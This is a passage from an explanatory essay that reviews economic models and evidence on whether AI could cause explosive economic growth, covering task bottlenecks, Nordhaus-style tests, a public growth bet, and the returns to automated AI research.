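Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute how long the bottlenecks will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in what seems to be a later version of Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

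Jones and Tonetti agree that the outcome depends on the last tasks left to people. Their examples of work that people will probably keep for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. These tasks resist automation for different reasons. Rewiring is hard for robots, a problem that better robots would solve. Professional sport needs people because spectators want to watch people, so better machines would not automate it, but it could hardly limit the output of steel or medicine.

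Suppose that 5 percent of tasks, by weight, can never be automated and machines become infinitely good at the other 95 percent. If workers don't change tasks, output rises 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, and 20-fold when it is 0.5. Over 20 years, that is growth of 6.6 or 16 percent a year. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at about half a percent a year. A permanent bottleneck therefore rules out unlimited growth but allows decades of growth far faster than any in American history.

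The ceiling also does not determine how fast output rises towards it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine arguments against explosive growth, find none of them decisive, and list rapid automation within a brief period as one of three things that could cause it. If AI could only double output, and did so in three years, growth would average 26 percent a year over that period. Spread over 15 years, the same doubling would require growth of less than 5 percent a year. In the medium term, how fast firms can adopt AI may matter as much as the elasticity. Speed also matters in Davidson and co-authors' model of research, in which inventions in one field help others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), growth in that model can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

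Comparing models by the share of tasks automated can be misleading. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research institute Epoch AI reports that growth in its simulations can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81 percent of tasks in private business, yet growth is about 2 percent a year. Epoch AI counts tasks that people do now, while Jones and Tonetti count tasks that people could have done in 1950, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

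### Nordhaus's tests

Instead of arguing about the last tasks, one can ask whether the economy already shows signs of breaking free. Nordhaus worked out what American statistics should look like if an economic singularity, his term for growth that accelerates without limit, were approaching. The 2021 version of his paper has six signs, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists:

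- Capital substitutes easily for labour.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
- The stock of capital rises relative to output, and the rise may accelerate.
- Computers and software become a larger part of that stock.
- More productivity growth escapes the official accounts.

Nordhaus's results were mostly negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing, and the capital stock was shrinking relative to output. Capital's share of income and the information share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that each would take roughly a century or more to approach 100 percent. Futurism, reporting on an early draft, counted two of seven conditions as met.

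The Stanford researchers kept three of the six signs and added nine. As of July 2026, they rate the evidence for transformation as strong on two indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output and productivity growth are both neutral. One of the strong ratings is for capital's share of income, but that share was already rising before the current wave of AI, and the Stanford method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise while firms build machines ahead of demand and fall later as each machine produces more, which makes one of Nordhaus's negative results weaker evidence than it seemed.

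These tests can detect a transformation that has begun, but if they find none, they can't show why. Output and productivity figures would look ordinary whether bottlenecks were holding back a very capable technology or most firms had barely started to use it.

### A bet on 15 percent

Predictions of double-digit growth are common among people who work in AI. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* relays an essay that collects several of them. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" raises the possibility of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The essay equates this with growth of 100 percent a year, which is perhaps uncharitable, as three doublings in a decade would need only 23 percent. It calls double-digit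 growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years.

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll bet on a similar view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll stakes $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho stakes $200,000 against a combined $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person after inflation is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bet will still count only humans.

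At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is fair if the probability is 20 percent, so it makes sense for Moll whether he thinks the true figure is 1 percent or 15 percent. The bet also does not settle the whole dispute about double-digit growth, since he would win even if the economy grew by 12 percent every year until 2033.

The bet is also a weak test of whether bottlenecks limit growth in the long run, because MacAskill would win after a single burst of growth. At an elasticity of 0.5, machines that became infinitely productive at 13 percent of tasks within one year would raise output by 15 percent, even if they never improved at anything else.

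## The case for explosive growth: machines that replace labour

An economy can save part of its output and use it to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, but labour currently is not. AI that could do people's work would change this, because investment would then expand the workforce as well. Most standard growth models predict far faster growth under that assumption.

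### Machines that build machines

Suppose an economy that still needs people saves 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Its capital is initially worth three times its annual output and earns a third of all income. Capital grows by about 3.3 percent in the first year, but output grows by only a third of that, because each new machine has fewer people to work with it. As capital outgrows output, replacing worn-out machines takes up a growing share of the saving. Growth stops when capital is worth five times annual output, since replacement then uses the whole 25 percent. By that point, output is only 29 percent higher than at the start.

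Now suppose that machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output is proportional to capital:

Y = A · K

growth rate = s · A − d

Here s is the saving rate, d is the share of capital that wears out each year, and A is technology, as before. Trammell and Korinek describe A in this economy as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

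| Output per unit of capital (A) | Growth with 25% saving and 5% depreciation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.33 | 3% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.4 | 30% |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. If annual output stays at a third of the value of capital, the economy grows about 3 percent a year, no faster than the world economy grows now, although growth no longer slows over time. Growth of 20 percent a year requires machines whose annual output is worth as much as the machines themselves.

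Whether machines could be that productive depends largely on what it costs to replace a worker. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy in which technology does not improve and investment is split between AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if replacing one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They assume that AI software will be as efficient as the brain, which by a common estimate performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, a machine worker would then cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent, which many Western countries have reached, would be enough.

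The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also within the range of estimates, a machine worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, which would close this tenfold gap in roughly eight years. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost about $100,000 in 2015.

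Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the objection that adding AI workers is like adding people. Doubling the population might double total output without making anyone richer, and people may not want many times more of the same goods. They accept that explosive growth would be harder without new technology, but point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over using only existing products.

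Full automation doesn't require robots to get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that if a machine could do all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages would eventually make it worth building. If the machine costs ten times as much as a worker today and wages rise by 2 percent a year, this would take 116 years.

### When output also buys ideas

So far A has stayed constant. If technology improves, machines become better at building machines and growth accelerates, even if the improvement is steady. Suppose A starts at a third and rises by 1 percent a year. After 110 years, the stock of machines is growing by 20 percent a year. If A rises by 5 percent a year, the stock reaches that growth rate after 23 years.

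Technology also depends on how much research an economy does. Growth economists describe the link with an idea production function:

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

The left side is the speed at which technology improves, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discovery. If φ is below 1, each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last.

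In the long run, technology grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the returns to research, or how many times technology doubles for each doubling of research input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about a third for the American economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. Rich countries have managed this by employing more and more researchers. As population growth slows, Davidson expects economic growth to slow too unless AI prevents it, so steady 2 percent growth is not a safe default assumption. He also found that most models of steady growth need one parameter to have an exact value. If it is slightly off, growth either dies out or explodes.

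Machines that do research would create a feedback loop, because output would buy more researchers, researchers would improve technology, and better technology would raise output. If the number of machines doubles and a fixed share of them do research, the extra machines alone double output. Technology also eventually improves by about a quarter, which brings output to about two and a half times its original level. Investment then grows by more than the stock of machines, so growth speeds up. In the example that began with 3 percent growth, the stock of machines would be growing by 20 percent a year after a little over 40 years, assuming that research improves technology immediately. About 14 years later, output would be infinite. The model breaks down at that point, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, but growth would already be explosive by then.

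The feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate growth if the returns to research and the share of income that goes to accumulable inputs add up to more than 1. Today the returns to research and capital's share are each about a third, so the total is about two-thirds. Full automation raises capital's share to 1 and the total to about one and a third. Automating research alone leaves the total at two-thirds, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that it raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. (Returns to research on AI itself may be much higher, which the next section examines.) Even if research can't go faster than some limit, perhaps because experiments have to follow one another, growth still accelerates if production is fully automated and technology keeps improving at a steady pace.

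Erdil and Besiroglu identify the expanding machine workforce, the loop through ideas, and the short burst from rapid automation discussed earlier as three drivers of explosive growth. In the case of rapid automation, if people keep 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output could rise 100-fold as workers move into the tasks that remain. They trust this last argument least because it assumes almost unlimited machine labour. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

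### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Human population growth may already have driven a similar loop. When food was scarce, more output fed a larger population, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and tested it on five regions that developed in isolation. The order of their populations in 10,000 BCE exactly matched the order of their technology levels in 1500. The odds of a perfect match by chance are 1 in 120. But Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals for farming than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking without any effect of population on ideas.

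After about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they got richer. More output no longer produced more people, and growth stopped accelerating within a few decades. Davidson argues from this history that AI workers would restore the feedback loop that had sped up growth for thousands of years, because more output would again produce more workers.

David Roodman, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model of this kind to world output since 10,000 BCE. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. These dates deserve little weight because the model assumes that higher output still leads to more people, and it predicts much faster growth since 1960 than occurred.

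The older data are also too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, and even Roodman's model fails to predict how fast growth rose then. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed one slow step between 1500 and 1900. Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each many times faster than the one before. If growth came in steps, history provides only two examples of a jump and no way to predict when a third would come. Davidson replies that anyone who rules out another step has to explain why the earlier ones happened. That seems right, but it means history gives us reason to keep an open mind about explosive growth rather than to expect it this century.

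### Growth that follows computing power

Hanson had modelled machine labour by 2001, in "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". In the model, machines are expensive at first and do only the jobs where their advantage over people is largest. As computing gets cheaper, they take over most jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at around 40 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast hardware is assumed to improve.

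Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related conclusion with a more general argument. He is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with enough computing power, and Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining it in economic terms. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which isn't needed for growth. If computing power keeps expanding, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, or about a third faster if machines also do the science and returns to research are a third.

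Restrepo stresses that this is not a singularity, because growth never becomes infinite. It stays finite because his model takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in the earlier models higher output funds more machines. Growth could still be explosive. He cites figures showing that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. At that pace, his formula gives output growth of 29 percent a year, or about 39 percent with automated science. These are long-run limits, and for physical work he counts energy as part of computing power, so the supply of chips could grow much faster than the economy.

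Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes growth in computing depend on economic decisions. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and run more digital workers on each. This raises output, part of which pays for further investment. The model also makes very fast investment disproportionately expensive, and users can add a fixed input such as land.

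Several of GATE's simplifications probably make automation look too fast. It leaves out the supply of training data, which may run short, and ranks tasks by a single measure of difficulty, so it doesn't separate office work from physical work, where AI has advanced more slowly. A benevolent planner with perfect foresight makes all the investment decisions, unless the user switches on uncertainty. GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which probably has the opposite effect. In models that rely only on accumulating machines, growth often levels off after full automation, and Epoch AI wants to test whether adding other research would change this.

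### Wages and the labour share

If machines can do all production work, labour's share of income falls towards zero in nearly all these models. How quickly depends partly on how fast computing capacity grows. Restrepo's lowest figure for the brain is 10^15 operations a second. At that figure, capacity would have to grow about 800,000-fold from his estimate of today's level before his formula guaranteed a labour share below 1 percent. That would take about 53 years at the 1980 to 2007 pace, or 16 if capacity doubled every ten months, as it recently has for Nvidia chips.

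Wages are harder to predict. In Trammell and Korinek's review, wages depend most on whether new technology makes machines or people more productive, but also on how well machines can substitute for people and whether natural resources are scarce. The table gives the review's long-run results for automated production, assuming new technology mostly improves machines.

| Machines as substitutes for people | Scarce natural resources? | Growth | Wages |
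|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect | No | Keeps accelerating | Rise rapidly |
| Perfect | No | Keeps accelerating | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect | Yes | Permanently faster | Rise or fall |
| Perfect | Yes | Permanently faster | Fall towards zero |

They compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants whose skills differ from those of the existing population raise that population's total wages, though not everyone's. Immigrants with identical skills leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce.

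Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and work there as before, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a group at least what they used to earn. Individual wages are still capped at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. The argument depends on people and computing power being the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, the zone would have to compete with machines for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks it matters less because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

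Equipment raises the same problem. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, better robots draw investment away from the tools that make people productive. If equipment earns a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

Wages could also rise for years before they fell. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found this pattern when they fitted a model of automated tasks to economic data. While some tasks still need people, automation moves workers into those tasks and gives them more equipment to work with, so wages rise. Once machines can do every task, workers have nowhere left to move, and wages settle at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise robust but not the size of the fall, since another version of the model could fit past data equally well and imply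 a different final wage. Restrepo adds that the path would be smoother if computing power were scarce. If the pace of automation depended on software breakthroughs instead, workers could suddenly lose much of their pay when machines became able to do the last task that had required people.

### Land, energy, regulation and slow investment

Some input will eventually run short. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can still accelerate if inputs that can be accumulated earn at least 68 percent of income, and natural resources now earn less than 5 percent. Only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land is built up, and the sunlight that reaches Earth carries at least a thousand times the energy people use. Even without efficiency gains, Erdil and Besiroglu see room for output to grow 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent a year.

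Trammell and Korinek also think that scarce resources would not limit growth soon. If resources always earn 5 percent of income and machines earn the rest, long-run growth is 20 times the growth rate of technology, so technology that improves by 1 percent a year eventually supports 20 percent growth. But if output starts at a third of capital, with the saving and depreciation rates used earlier, growth takes about 110 years to reach even 12 percent. In this model, scarce land hardly lowers the ceiling on growth, but reaching that ceiling within decades requires productive machines or fast technological progress.

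Governments could also hold AI back by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts, or limiting the use of copyrighted data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades in enough countries, because AI would offer enormous economic and military advantages. They cite England's attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, which smugglers defeated. But England was trying to keep technology from rivals, so the example is weaker evidence about whether countries would limit AI at home. Davidson adds that one country without limits would be enough for explosive growth. If it started with 5 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest grew by 3 percent, it would produce half the world's output in about 13 years.

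The objection that physical investment is slow seems harder to dismiss. Factories, power stations and mines take years to build, however many digital workers are available to plan them. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. They add that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its peak, so explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate. But China was catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. Davidson observes that some businesses grow by 30 percent a year, but a single firm can hire workers and buy equipment from the rest of the economy.

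Erdil and Besiroglu think each of these obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and say the same of slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to deploy, and flawed GDP statistics. They rate four other objections as very unlikely to succeed: unexpectedly hard research, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits. Unreliable AI matters for the debate over risk because companies that can't trust their systems will keep people in charge of important decisions, which could limit growth.

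Obstacles that are individually unlikely to prevent explosive growth can still add up. If five independent obstacles each had a 15 percent chance of preventing it, the chance of avoiding all five would be only 44 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the obstacles to be related, since very capable AI would help to overcome most of them. If AI arrives that can do nearly all work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 percent, and they consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

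Davidson is more cautious. In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. This combined at least a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with at least a one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. The second number depends most on physical and social bottlenecks, which he had spent very little time on. His estimate is also not fully independent of Erdil and Besiroglu's, because Open Philanthropy, where he worked, supported their study.

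## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Most routes to explosive growth need new machines, and factories take years to build. If AI systems can do AI research, a faster feedback loop could run on the chips that AI companies already own. Better software would give a company more and better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

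They also estimate the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million virtual researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

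### The threshold

The idea production function needs only one change to cover this case. Let A be software efficiency, or how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, research effort R equals C · A, and the function becomes:

dA/dt = A^φ · (C · A)^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = C^λ · A^(λ + φ − 1)

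Growth speeds up as software improves only if the exponent λ + φ − 1 is positive. As long as φ is below 1, that is the same as:

λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The left side is the returns to research. Each round of progress adds more researchers than the next round needs if this value is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1.

Suppose φ is 0 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With returns of r, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

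| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 41.8 |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.4 |

At returns of 1.2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Real software would reach some physical limit first.

Progress could still be fast with returns below 1, because automation could also cause a one-off jump in research effort. If effort rose tenfold overnight, the next doubling at returns of 0.8 would take less than two months instead of 12. Progress would then slow, but would take more than five years to fall back to its old pace.

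### What the returns seem to be

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated laboratory, so researchers make their estimates from historical data, comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort to improve it grew. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for computer chess, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill for both vision and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects their results.

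| Field | Estimate by | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Three of the four central values are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The true returns on a fixed stock of chips could well be lower, because computing power grew quickly in the same years and some of the software gains depended on it. They could also be higher, since most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people named as authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

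Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI progress would accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and returns of about 1.4, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Progress is then ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.6, and the multiple should be below 2 because researchers duplicate some work. With the same returns and a λ of 1, progress still becomes ten times as fast, after about 23 months, but it would not if returns were below 1.

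### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The threshold is based on the assumption that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model divides AI research into tasks and combines them with the CES formula. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without enlarging the virtual workforce. The slower of the two therefore determines the long-run pace, and an explosion requires returns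 above 1 on both.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, based on AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. He measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. After removing the growth that came from extra computing power, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

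When he varies the inputs across the published evidence, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The 49 percent mostly reflects disagreement about one input, the growth of efficiency, for which his four sources' estimates range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. Using only the lowest estimate would give efficiency returns of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.4.

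The capability estimate of 3.45 is probably less secure than it looks. It is based on the lengths of 96 test tasks, and real research projects can take months. If long tasks make up more of real research than of METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates less. At the lowest value Tadepalli considers, capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it can't describe fully automated research, because people in the model always keep some tasks.

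### How feedback could overcome bottlenecks

Hardware and money can strengthen the software loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of technologies in which progress in one speeds up discovery in others, and higher output pays for more research inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a matrix whose entries show how much a 1 percent improvement in one input speeds up the growth of another. In their model, progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, is above 1.

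As an invented example, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software discovery by 0.8 percent and hardware discovery by 0.3 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware discovery by 0.6 percent and software discovery by 0.3 percent. Progress in each technology would slow down on its own, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1, but the two together accelerate because the matrix of these four effects has a dominant eigenvalue of 1.02, which is above 1.

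Fast enough automation of both software and hardware research is what lets growth in Davidson and his co-authors' model explode despite bottlenecks. Tadepalli's formula for a single field shows how that can happen. If AI labour were unlimited, the most research that L people could support would be:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and people still do 5 percent of the tasks, research can reach at most 400 times what people could do alone. Halving their share quadruples that limit. A fixed set of human tasks therefore limits research, but the limit rises as that set shrinks, and research can accelerate if the limit rises fast enough.

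A remaining bottleneck need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough. Whether it will be fast enough is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, conclude that current feedback is too weak for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

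returns to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency

They set the first number at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third number at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second number then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

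Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point on the index. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, compared with little or no clear benefit in February 2025, and the index rose by 16 points over roughly that time. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the actual gain even further below the threshold, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

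This conclusion depends a lot on how fast software efficiency is improving. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different stages of development. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still triple each year, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent per point, below the estimated gain. But research inputs may now be growing faster, which would lower the returns. An estimated gain of 9 percent against a threshold of 15 percent is therefore weak evidence that the loop has not yet taken off, and no evidence that it won't do so later.

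### The laboratories' own figures

The companies know far more about their own research than outsiders do, and in 2026 they published some of it. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision | About 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
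| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions on which its model beat human researchers | 50%, 2025 models | 64%, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Level of early 2026 | 100 times as high, July 2026 |

The trend is steep on every measure, but most of them track how much the companies use AI rather than how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code but estimate only a fourfold gain in productivity. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

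If AI did that 26 percent of the work infinitely fast and gave no help with the rest, Tadepalli's formula, with his preferred elasticity of 0.61, would limit the speed-up to roughly 2.2 times. AI does help with the rest, so the true limit is higher. Even so, the work that still needs closer human involvement has a large effect on the total speed-up.

However, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Companies also have yet to publish the most useful figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. Without those figures, outsiders have to infer the strength of the feedback loop from surveys.

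### Chips, experiments and retraining

Virtual researchers would need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to work such as experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of models. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software progress alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it reduces the computing each experiment needs but also allows larger training runs, which the experiments would then have to match. Whether experiments have to grow like this is unclear. Small experiments can give misleading results about what works at large scale, but researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller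 ones.

A related problem is that many software improvements help only with more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied this by retraining older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Of the roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency that the researchers account for between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might therefore invent algorithms that it couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic reading, in which developers looked for algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips, and might look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

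Retraining limits how fast AI research can speed itself up, because a new model can't help with research until it has finished training, and training a leading model can take three months or more. The growth formula leaves out this delay and assumes that every improvement helps immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. He proves that capability can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last. The earlier growth models reach infinity because they don't include this delay.

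Growth can still accelerate with a fixed generation time if each generation brings a larger proportional gain. Ord finds a different path plausible, in which progress speeds up as machines take over from people, settles at a fast but steady rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

This matters for the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, which ends with software efficiency doubling about every two weeks, or growing roughly 100-fold during a three-month training run. That pace would require much shorter training runs or large improvements without full retraining. Both are possible to some extent, since more efficient training takes less time and developers already improve finished models with further training, but nobody knows how far either can go.

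Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. This method suits AI research fairly well, but in biology, checking an attempt often means waiting for a laboratory experiment.

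### Why GDP might not follow

A software explosion could fail to show up in the growth statistics, again because some work is easier to check than other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and they consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while improving much more slowly at running a building site or handling a difficult client.

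Measures of AI progress can hide this gap. Ord points out that even an infinite METR time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks in the test. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or doing original work.

Better software alone would add little to GDP, about 2 percent in Jones and Tonetti's example. AI with broader abilities would add much more, but Chan and colleagues note that new technologies would still have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

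AI companies can buy more chips for a while without any visible effect on GDP, because the money comes from their revenue and from investors. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, which can't continue for long without a much larger economy. A company with $50 billion in revenue that tripled it every year would exceed today's American GDP in six years. Unless AI raises output substantially, the money for new chips will stop growing at that pace, and the loop will have to rely on software alone.

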